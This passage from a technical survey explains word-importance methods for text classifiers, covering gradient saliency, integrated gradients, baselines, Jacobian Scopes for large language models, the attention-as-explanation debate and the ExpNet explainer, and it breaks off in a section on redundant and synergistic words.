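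For deeper networks, this doesn't settle the matter in favour of gradient × input. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested how well different configurations reveal words that a classifier uses as shortcuts, and found that some configurations other researchers had dismissed could outperform those thought to be better. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, chose the L2 norm because of those results. They computed L2 scores for 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, and grouped reviews with similar high-scoring words. In one of the five groups the top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because the reviewers had written ratings like "4 / 10", which reveal the label. A developer looking for shortcuts doesn't need the sign of the scores, because it is enough to notice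 that the classifier uses the digits.

Similar names can refer to different scores. Liu and colleagues' "input × gradient" multiplies the two vectors number by number and then takes the L2 norm, so it is never negative. It gives "superb" 0.67 and "dull" 0.89, the opposite order from the dot product. A similar problem arises if the classifier splits a word such as "lackadaisical" into four pieces, because their scores must be combined. Adding them makes sense for gradient × input, where each score estimates a change in the logit, but adding norms favours words with many pieces.

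### From pixels to words

The method came to text from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, so they approximated it near one image I₀ by the first-order Taylor expansion

S(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where S is the class score and w is its derivative at I₀. They then treated w like the weights of a linear classifier. A pixel has three colour channels and therefore three derivatives, and they kept the largest in absolute value. They described the result as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most.

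Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied this to film reviews. They represented each word by a column of zeros with a single 1, which picks the word's embedding out of a table, and differentiated with respect to that 1. The chain rule gives the dot product g · e, which measures the effect of slightly shrinking or growing the word's whole embedding without changing its direction. They took the absolute value, which discards the sign. They scored sentences in the same way and kept the top fifth of each review. A separate classifier labelled these extracts almost as accurately as the full reviews (82.8 against 83.0 per cent). This is evidence that the sentences express sentiment, but because a different classifier did the labelling, it is not evidence that the scores are faithful to the network that produced them.

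For sentiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, plotted all of a word's derivatives instead of reducing them to one score. Their heatmap had one row per word and one cell for each of the 60 embedding dimensions, coloured by the absolute value of the derivative. In "I hate the movie", all three of their recurrent networks had the largest derivatives at "hate", and the most accurate network had derivatives near zero at the other words.

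### Logit or probability

These early papers took gradients of different quantities. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, and Denil and colleagues used the training loss, computed as if the network's prediction were wrong. Li and colleagues defined saliency on the class score but described their heatmaps as derivatives of the loss.

For two classes with logits z₊ and z₋ and a positive probability p, the gradient of the probability is

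∂p/∂e = p(1 − p) × (∂z₊/∂e − ∂z₋/∂e).

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word in a text, so it cannot change the words' ranking, but it can make all their scores tiny. With logits of 2.0 and −1.0, p is 0.95 and the factor is 0.045. At p = 0.9999, the factor is 0.0001. Scores from a confident prediction therefore cannot be compared with scores from a doubtful one, even when the two texts are similar.

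The bracket can change how words rank because it also includes the negative logit. Suppose gradient × input gives "superb" a score of 0.8 for the positive logit and 0 for the negative one, and gives "dull" −0.1 and 1.5. For the positive logit alone, the score for "superb" is eight times as large in magnitude. For the probability, "superb" scores 0.045 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.036 and "dull" scores 0.045 × (−0.1 − 1.5) = −0.072, which is twice as large in magnitude.

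Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw class scores (logits) when they generated images typical of a class, because a search for high probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. That is a good reason when the goal is to find inputs that the network scores highly for one class. Explaining why a classifier chose positive over negative requires both logits. A single logit also has no fixed meaning, since adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged. For two classes, the difference z₊ − z₋ is a sensible compromise, because it reflects the comparison and its gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier grows confident.

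Denil and colleagues chose a loss with a similar advantage. If the predicted class has probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by −(1 − p), which is close to 0 when the prediction is confident. Switching the label to the other class changes the factor to p, which is close to 1 for the same predictions.

### Saturation

Using logits removes the flattening that the softmax causes, but a network can flatten at any earlier layer as well. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable:

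f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. Suppose x is the amount of praise that a network extracts from the only opinion word in a review. At x = 2 the output is 1, and without the word it would be 0, so the word accounts for the whole output. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so every way of reducing the gradient to a single score gives the word 0. This problem is called saturation. More evidence no longer changes the output, and the gradient measures only the effect of more evidence. Two words with overlapping evidence can together saturate the output even if neither would alone.

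Smooth functions saturate gradually. At x = 6, the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has an output of 0.9975 and a slope of about 0.0025, so gradient × input is about 0.015. But reducing x to 0 would lower the output by almost 0.5.

Gradient × input can also overstate the effect of evidence. The function max(0, x − 1) is 0 until x passes 1 and then rises with slope 1. At x = 2 its output is 1, so removing the evidence would lower the output by 1. Gradient × input gives 2, twice the true change, because it applies the slope at x = 2 to the whole distance from 0.

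### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to measure the slope along the whole journey. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, through the points x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1, and averages the gradient on the way. The score of the ith number in the input is

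IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the classifier's output. For the flattening function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct answer. It is also correct for max(0, x − 1), where the halves swap places.

The scores always sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

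IG₁ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, F changes at a rate of Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ, and adding up that rate along the path gives the total change in F. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of the scores. A score of 0.2 contributes 0.2 to a known total, but an L2 norm of 0.2 can't be interpreted that way.

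In a text classifier, the xᵢ are the individual numbers in the embeddings. Adding the scores of the numbers that belong to one word gives a signed word score, and the word scores still sum to the change in output. Liu and colleagues take an L2 norm instead when they test the method, so their word scores have no sign and no longer sum to the change in output. Even when the scores are added, BERT's marker tokens at the beginning and end of the text can receive part of the total. If they do and the display leaves them out, the visible words' scores won't sum to the change in output.

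Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report computing 20 to 300 gradients, so the method takes far more computation than a plain gradient but less than LIME. In the example above, 20 evenly spaced points give 0.9 if the software counts the slope at the kink as 0. Completeness provides a check, because a gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output means the path needs more points.

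The total is fixed, but how it is divided among the inputs depends on the path. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so it gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Another method raises the inputs one at a time and averages the scores over both orders. The input raised second gets the full score, so each input averages 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective". They defend the straight path as the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play identical roles.

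### Which baseline suits text

A black picture is an obvious baseline for images. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest embeddings made entirely of zeros. They also advise checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. A two-class sentiment classifier cannot meet that condition for both classes, since its probabilities sum to 1. Suppose it gives the review "A superb film with wonderful acting" a 0.95 probability of positive. The scores sum to 0.55 if its output at the baseline is 0.40, and to 0.25 if a different baseline gives 0.70. Both sets of scores are valid, but they measure changes from different baselines, so a report of the scores has to include the baseline and its output.

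The zero vector is a convenient baseline, but usually no token has it as an embedding, so the classifier was not trained on it. For models first trained on masked text, such as BERT, the mask token's embedding is an alternative. Another is the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a standard length. However, a text made up only of masks or padding is hardly a neutral review. Many networks also add a vector for each word's position to its embedding, and the user has to decide whether the baseline keeps it. Keeping it seems better, since the scores are meant to measure the contribution of the words, not of their positions.

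Even with a good baseline, integrated gradients uses the model's gradients at unrealistic inputs along the path. A point halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "superb" does not represent a word, and a whole review of such points is less like real text than any of LIME's fragments. Liu and colleagues examined this problem in LLaMA-3.2, an open language model, using a prompt that leads it to predict the word "liberal". The plain gradient identified "Columbia" as the most influential token, whereas integrated gradients gave most of the influence to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia".

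They traced this to the start of the path. At α = 0.01 the input is almost blank, and the gradients are very large and concentrated on the earliest positions, because such models rely heavily on the first tokens, whatever they are. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. LLaMA rescales each token's vector to a standard length before processing it, so a tiny change to a nearly blank vector becomes a large one, which probably explains why the start of the path contributes so much.

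Liu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models, but in their own tests it beat every other method they tried for one model on one translation dataset. Their diagnosis also depends on a zero baseline, and a path between embeddings of real tokens might work better. They mention that Sanyal and Ren have adapted the path to the discrete embeddings of language models.

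### Small moves and whole words

The plain gradient does not depend on a path, but it measures the effect of tiny changes to a word's embedding, which no writer can make. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, and the words in a vocabulary occupy only separate points in it. An editor can delete "superb" or replace it with "decent", but cannot shift its embedding by one per cent.

The difficulty is clearest with the L2 norm. Liu and colleagues prove that, for moves of a small length ε, the largest possible change in the logit is approximately ε times the L2 norm, and that a move in the direction of the gradient achieves it, but there may be no word in that direction. In the example with two-dimensional embeddings, "wonderful" is at (0.2, 1.0) with a gradient of (1.0, 0.0), so its L2 norm of 1.00 comes entirely from the first number. If "passable" is at (0.2, 0.1), swapping the words changes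 only the second number, so the predicted effect on the logit is zero. The real effect depends on how the network behaves between the two points, which the gradient at "wonderful" does not measure.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem in their first experiments. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the derivatives of their simplest network were large only in the second clause. The heatmap therefore suggested that "I hate the movie" had little effect on the output. But the network classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive with high confidence. The negative classification must have come from "I hate the movie", despite its small derivatives. They concluded that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may not handle highly non-linear cases. In the later paper on erasure, Li and colleagues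 called the linearity behind derivative saliency an "overly strong assumption".

A linear approximation can be poor in its details and still pick out the right words, so gradients are still worth using, with caution. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) found in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* that gradient-based scores did best overall across three tasks and three kinds of network. The safest check on a single text is to delete or replace the highest-scoring words and see whether the output changes as predicted.

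The slope at a point can also misrepresent how the function behaves nearby. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to the flattening function above changes the output by at most 0.001, but the slope near x = 2 now swings between −1 and 1. Deep networks have many small kinks and ripples like these, so plain gradient scores are often noisy. SmoothGrad, a method from image recognition, averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. This helps with ripples but not with saturation, because the flattening function's slope is also zero just to either side of x = 2.

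The same arithmetic makes gradients open to manipulation. A developer who wanted to hide a classifier's reliance on a word could in principle add a component that barely affects the predictions but dominates their gradients. Integrated gradients is harder to manipulate this way because the ripple adds at most 0.001 to the exact integral, but approximating that integral by averaging gradients at 20 points could still be badly off.

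### Gradient scores for large language models

A large language model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. It can serve as a text classifier if the prompt contains a review and asks for its sentiment, and the logits of the tokens "positive" and "negative" then play the part of class logits. *Jacobian Scopes* offers three scores for such models. The model's last layer produces a vector y, and the logits are z = Wy, where W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of one input token. All three scores have the form

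score = L2 norm of v · J,

and they differ in the direction v. Each takes a single backward pass.

Semantic Scope sets v to the row of W for a chosen output token. The score is then the L2 norm of the gradient of that token's logit, which is the familiar gradient-norm score under a new name. In LLaMA-3.2, it linked the prediction "conservative" to "the South" and "liberal" to "Columbia". Liu and colleagues present these links as a sign of possible political bias in the model.

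Fisher Scope concerns the whole set of next-token probabilities, which is useful in translation, where several continuations may be equally good. Its v is the direction in which a small change to y alters those probabilities most. To find it, the method computes the matrix

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where p is the vector of probabilities and diag(p) has the same numbers on its diagonal, and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Temperature Scope sets v to the direction of y itself. A longer y in the same direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the model more confident without changing its favourite token, so the score measures a token's influence on confidence.

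Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six open models with between one and four billion parameters by blanking out the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct next token fell. The best of the three Scopes significantly beat the better of two older gradient methods in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The margins were often small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random choice. On LLaMA-3.2 1B with narrative passages, their measure was −0.26 for random tokens, −1.28 for their version of gradient × input and −1.32 for Fisher Scope, where more negative is better. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes to the input, but in these models they evidently also carry information about the effect of blanking out a whole token.

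None of the three scores has a sign, so they cannot separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are linear approximations, and a larger model does not change this. Fisher Scope also adds little for a classifier with two classes, because it ranks the tokens exactly as the L2 norm of the gradient of z₊ − z₋ does. The rankings match because the matrix F then has only one direction with a non-zero eigenvalue, the difference between the two rows of W.

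## How attention weights are read as word scores

Most current text classifiers contain attention layers. An attention layer replaces a set of vectors, usually one per token, with their weighted average, and it calculates new weights for every text. Because each token gets a weight, people sometimes read the weights as word scores. This requires no extra computation, since the classifier already calculates the weights to make its prediction.

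LIME and gradient saliency both measure how the output responds to a change in the text. An attention weight is an intermediate number in the model's calculation, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether it also reflects a word's effect on the output.

### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

BERT and most newer language models are transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers. For each token, an attention layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query q with the key kₜ of every token t:

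sₜ = q · kₜ / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns these scores into weights,

aₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and the result is the weighted average of the values, a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. The query and the keys determine how much each token counts in the average. The values determine what it contributes.

Every token has its own query, so a text of n tokens produces an n × n table of weights. To get one score per token, the user has to pick a row. Classifiers like BERT add a classification token, which represents no word, to the start of the text and compute their logits from that token's final vector. Users therefore usually pick the row for the classification token's query.

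Suppose the text is "Popular film, dull plot" and only the four words count as tokens. If the scores sₜ are 1.39 for "film", 1.10 for "dull", 0.69 for "popular" and 0 for "plot", their exponentials are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each by the total of 10 gives weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

An exponential is always positive, so no word can have a negative weight, however strongly it counts against the predicted class. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one whether the classifier is confident or undecided, so a display that colours the largest weights will highlight something even in a text with no evidence for either class. Integrated gradients scores also have a fixed sum, but that sum is the change in output from the baseline.

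The fixed sum also makes weights hard to compare between texts. IMDB film reviews average 179 tokens in the version that several of the studies below used, while Stanford Sentiment Treebank sentences average 19. A weight of 0.05 is about nine times the average in a typical IMDB review, but slightly below average in a typical Treebank sentence.

### Several heads and several layers

A transformer layer has several attention heads, which work side by side with their own queries, keys and values. BERT's standard version has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Lopardo and colleagues describe the two most common ways to combine the heads of a layer, which are to take each token's average weight or its largest. Suppose that a classifier has three heads, and that the first produces the weights above:

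| Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| film | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| dull | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| plot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

"Film" has the highest average because all three heads give it a fairly large weight. "Popular" has the highest maximum because of head 3 alone. The averages sum to one, but the maxima sum to 1.70. Neither method accounts for how much the classifier uses each head. If later calculations ignore head 3, its weight of 0.60 for "popular" has no effect on the output, but it still puts "popular" at the top of the maximum column.

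In the first layer, the vector at the position of "bad" represents that word and its position. After one attention layer, it also contains information from other words, such as "not". A large weight on that position in the last layer may therefore reflect "not" as much as "bad".

Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to trace the weights back to the original tokens. Suppose that in the first layer the position of "bad" takes 0.6 of its new vector from "not" and 0.4 from itself, while the position of "not" takes everything from itself. In the second layer, the classification token gives a weight of 0.9 to the position of "bad" and 0.1 to that of "not". Rollout gives "not" a score of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 and "bad" a score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, the reverse of their order in the second layer's weights. The usual version also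 accounts for skip connections, which add each position's old vector to its new one. Like a single layer's weights, rollout leaves out the values.

### Do the weights agree with other scores?

Most of the debate concerned an older, simpler network, a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. An LSTM is a recurrent network. A bidirectional one reads the text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, at each position. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, using a learned vector in place of the query.

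Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with leave-one-out scores and the absolute value of gradient × input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

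On IMDB reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means the two scores order about 68 per cent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The τ between its attention weights and gradients was about 0.65 on IMDB and 0.81 on hospital records of patients with anaemia. They suspect that recurrence lowers the agreement, since each hidden state can contain information from any word in the text, while the display assigns that state's weight to one word. But some of the agreement in the simpler network comes from how they computed the gradients. They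 held the attention weights fixed, so each word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by other factors.

Many words in a review have almost no effect, and the order in which two methods rank such words is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out correlated much better with each other than either did with attention, although the same noise affects them. Even the main reply to their paper accepted this experiment as convincing. But the experiment doesn't show which score is wrong, because gradients can miss a word's effect when the model is saturated, and leave-one-out can miss a redundant word. Jain and Wallace also say that neither is a gold standard.

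### Can different weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace's second test changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the attention layer gave a large weight to "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the network's output was 0.01, where 0 means negative. They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and other words and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that highlighting "waste" is misleading about the reason for the output if the network would have given the same output with weights that favoured "was".

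They searched for such alternatives across all their datasets, allowing the output probabilities to change by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. They compared sets of weights using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have no words in common. For many texts, they found alternatives whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital records that the network had classified as showing diabetes. In these records, a few words seem to decide the classification, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

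Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this procedure has too much freedom. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights after training, separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights that combine into a single output, so finding other weights that give the same output is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one of several explanations, and that it isn't false just because another exists.

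Their argument about freedom is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't explain why even randomly shuffling the weights often had so little effect. A likely reason is that the hidden states are similar. If every position already encodes the sentiment of the whole review, any weighted average of the positions gives the same result. In that case the weights have little effect on the output, and a position's weight isn't a score for the word at that position.

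Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest replaces the learned weights with equal ones and retrains the network. On two collections of news and newsgroup texts, this reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed positives against false ones, only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both collections, arguing that attention cannot explain much in a network that does not need it.

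Another test is to train the same network eight times from different random starting points and see how much the attention weights vary when nobody manipulates them. The weights were surprisingly stable on the Treebank but varied widely on hospital records without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less striking.

The remaining two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible, by minimising

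(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention),

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. They then gave the weights from both networks to a simple network that processes each word without its context, to see whether the weights would help it classify. The table shows the F1 scores:

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
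| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four datasets it did much worse with the adversary's weights. This is the best evidence in favour of attention, because it shows that the LSTM gives more weight to words that are informative about the label. But a word can be informative about the label without being the reason for the LSTM's prediction.

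The adversary's results also partly support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the version in the table had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's, and the two networks' weights diverged by 0.615 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that attention is easy to manipulate, though less so than the text-by-text search suggested, and they advise caution about treating it as the one faithful account of a prediction. But the adversary is a different network and may process the reviews differently, in which case both sets of weights could be faithful, each to its own network.

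### Removing what the weights point to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, which is an easier test than whether they identify important words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the rest of the network, so the recurrent layers could not affect the comparison. The classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes.

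Serrano and Smith found that removing the input with the largest attention weight nearly always changed the class probabilities more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were almost equal and so were the effects. This supports using attention as a rough guide. But in a network whose last attention layer weighs whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of documents. They suggest that this is partly because several sentences contain the same evidence, so when one is removed, the rescaled weights shift to those that remain.

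They then removed inputs in order of weight until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight often needed fewer than a random order, but it did worse than ranking by the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 networks that mix neighbouring words before attention, the derivative ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the test texts. Ranking by the derivative multiplied by the weight often did slightly better than the derivative alone.

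Unlike the attention weight, the derivative reflects how the rest of the network uses an input. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses the same three rankings but deletes the tokens from the text, so it tests word scores and not only the attention layer.

### Why use attention at all?

By 2020 there was evidence that attention weights are informative and evidence that they are unreliable. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued that the debate had overlooked obvious alternatives such as gradient × input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out. The goal of most papers on the subject was to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. These methods are designed for that purpose, and they cover the whole calculation from the embeddings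 to the output. Attention covers only one step in the middle, where each word's vector may already contain information from other words. Saving computation or coding effort is a weak reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients.

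This argument is persuasive about which method to try first, but it doesn't show that gradients are faithful. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and they warn that some have produced unreliable results. They also think attention is worth studying for other purposes, such as learning what individual heads do.

The negative results may not carry over to other tasks. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal weights badly damaged a translation system, while random weights hardly affected text classifiers. For auditors, the most worrying result they cite is by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained networks to give little attention to forbidden words while still relying on them. An auditor who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that the network ignored those words.

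### Three scores for the same classifier

The experiments show that attention, gradients and LIME disagree, but large networks are too complicated for researchers to see exactly why. Lopardo and colleagues chose a classifier simple enough that they could work out all three scores by algebra. It has one attention layer with K heads, applies a linear formula to each head's output, and averages the results. If the average, f, is positive, the classifier labels the review positive.

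Take a single head, and let w be the weights of the final linear formula. Define a token's contribution as cₜ = w · vₜ, the number that the final formula gives for its value vector. The output is then

f = a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ.

The attention score is aₜ alone, so it leaves out cₜ, which depends on the value vector and the final layer. Since cₜ can be positive, negative or zero, aₜ doesn't even determine the direction of the word's effect.

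Their first theorem gives the gradient of f with respect to the embedding of token t:

aₜ × [Wᵥᵀw + (cₜ − f)/√d × Wₖᵀq],

where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the values and keys. With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value while its weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing its key, which draws attention towards the token or away from it. Extra attention raises the output only if the token's contribution is greater than f, the weighted average of all the contributions. Taking the dot product with the embedding gives a simpler formula for gradient × input:

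aₜ × [cₜ + sₜ(cₜ − f)].

The attention weight is a factor in both formulas, which helps explain why attention and gradient scores often correlate. For tokens whose contribution is close to f, the second term of the gradient vanishes. The gradient's L2 norm is then proportional to the attention weight, so ranking these tokens by either one gives the same order.

The second theorem concerns LIME, in a version that replaces words with a placeholder token instead of deleting them. For a text of distinct words, the score of the word at position t is approximately

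3/2 × (aₜcₜ − a′ₜc′ₜ),

again averaged over heads, where a′ₜ and c′ₜ are the weight and contribution that the placeholder would have at the same position. In words, LIME compares what the word adds to the output with what the placeholder would add. The approximation improves as the number of positions the classifier can read grows. (The theorem prints the exponent of the error term without its minus sign, which the proof includes.)

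The factor of 3/2 appears to be a mistake. Under the theorem's assumptions, the classifier is almost additive, and LIME recovers the terms of an additive formula exactly, so the factor should be 1. The proof assumes that every number of deletions is equally likely among samples that keep a given word, but those samples tend to have fewer deletions. The error multiplies all scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their order or signs.

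Return to "Popular film, dull plot" and the weights of head 1. Suppose that the contributions are −2 for "dull", 1 for "popular" and 0 for the other two words. The output is 0.30 × (−2) + 0.20 × 1 = −0.40, so the review is negative. Suppose also that LIME's placeholder contributes nothing and gets the same weight as the word it replaces:

| Word | Attention | Contribution c | LIME | Gradient × input |
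|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| dull | 0.30 | −2 | −0.60 | −1.13 |
| popular | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| plot | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Film" has the largest attention weight but a LIME score of zero. "Dull" has the second largest weight and pushes the output down, but the weight doesn't show the direction. Lopardo and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a real review. Both ways of combining heads ranked "popular" first, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did.

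The effect of removing "film" depends on how it is removed. If a placeholder takes over its weight, the output stays at −0.40. If the word is deleted and the other weights rise to fill the gap, the output falls to −0.67. "Film" contributes nothing directly, but by taking 40 per cent of the attention it weakens the effect of "dull" and "popular". Multiplying its weight by its contribution gives a score of zero, which misses this effect.

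The theorems apply to one layer, without the non-linear steps or skip connections of a full transformer. The LIME theorem also assumes that the text is short compared with the number of positions available, and that padding tokens fill the rest and receive attention. Under its assumptions, every weight becomes very small as the number of positions grows, so the theorem doesn't cover a head that puts most of its attention on one word. Lopardo and colleagues did find a good match on a review of 99 tokens, in a classifier that reads up to 256.

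To test deeper networks, they trained a classifier with six layers of six heads and compared its LIME scores for one review with the average attention weights in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, and it rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. They attribute the negative correlation to the review being negative, which gave the words with the most attention negative LIME scores. A single example can't establish how close the relationship usually is, but it suggests that attention carries some information about the size of a word's effect.

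### Training a network to read the weights

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn attention patterns into word scores, instead of using a fixed rule such as an average, a maximum or rollout. BERT stays unchanged. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention weights from the classification token to that token, and from that token to the classification token, in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and ExpNet marks the token as important if its score exceeds 0.5.

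ExpNet learns from texts in which people or a language model have marked the words that justify the label. Mihaila tested it on sentiment, grammatical correctness and hate speech. People had marked the hate speech data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training data for the other two tasks. In each experiment, ExpNet was trained on two tasks and tested on finding the words that human annotators had marked in the third. Its F1 scores were 0.398 for sentiment, 0.468 for grammar and 0.473 for hate speech. Average attention in the last layer scored 0.327, 0.353 and 0.362 on the same tasks, and rollout scored 0.133 for sentiment.

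Much of that advantage could come from the number of words marked. Mihaila made each of the 13 comparison methods mark a fixed number of words per text, but let the number vary for ExpNet. For grammar the fixed number was 15, which was enough for average attention to mark every word the annotators had marked, but also many they had not. For sentiment, ExpNet's recall of 0.660 and precision of 0.285 imply that it marked more than twice as many words as the annotators did. Average attention had a higher precision, 0.364, but a recall of only 0.295. On a measure that depends only on how a method ranks the words, ExpNet came first for sentiment, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

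Training lets ExpNet treat heads differently and use both directions of attention, which a plain average cannot do. The benefit varied by task. For sentiment, the classification token's weights alone did almost as well as all 24 numbers, while for hate speech, the weights in the opposite direction alone did better (0.503) than the full set. ExpNet processes about 14 texts per second, compared with 0.12 for LIME.

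However, these tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. ExpNet learns to mark the words that people would mark, and nothing in its training tests whether BERT's prediction depends on those words. If a classifier relied on a shortcut such as "Posting", an explainer trained this way could highlight sensible words instead and hide the fault. Mihaila defends the choice because deleting words creates unnatural texts. This is a fair criticism of deletion tests, but agreement with people is no substitute when the purpose is to find where the classifier differs from them.

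ExpNet's scores, like the attention weights they come from, have no sign and apply to single tokens. They may therefore miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad", as Mihaila acknowledges.

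## Why the scores list redundant words and hide words that work together

A word's effect often depends on which other words are in the text, but its score is a single number. The method determines how that score reflects redundancy and synergy. The toy classifiers EITHER, BOTH and EXACTLY ONE are simple enough that we can calculate every score exactly.

The classifier EITHER outputs 1 if a text contains at least one of two words, BOTH outputs 1 if it contains both, and EXACTLY ONE outputs 1 if it contains only one. Suppose the text to be explained contains both words and many others that all three classifiers ignore.

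### The scores for three toy classifiers

Leave-one-out deletes one of the two words. EITHER still outputs 1, so the word scores 0. BOTH drops from 1 to 0, so the word scores 1. EXACTLY ONE rises from 0 to 1, so the word scores −1.

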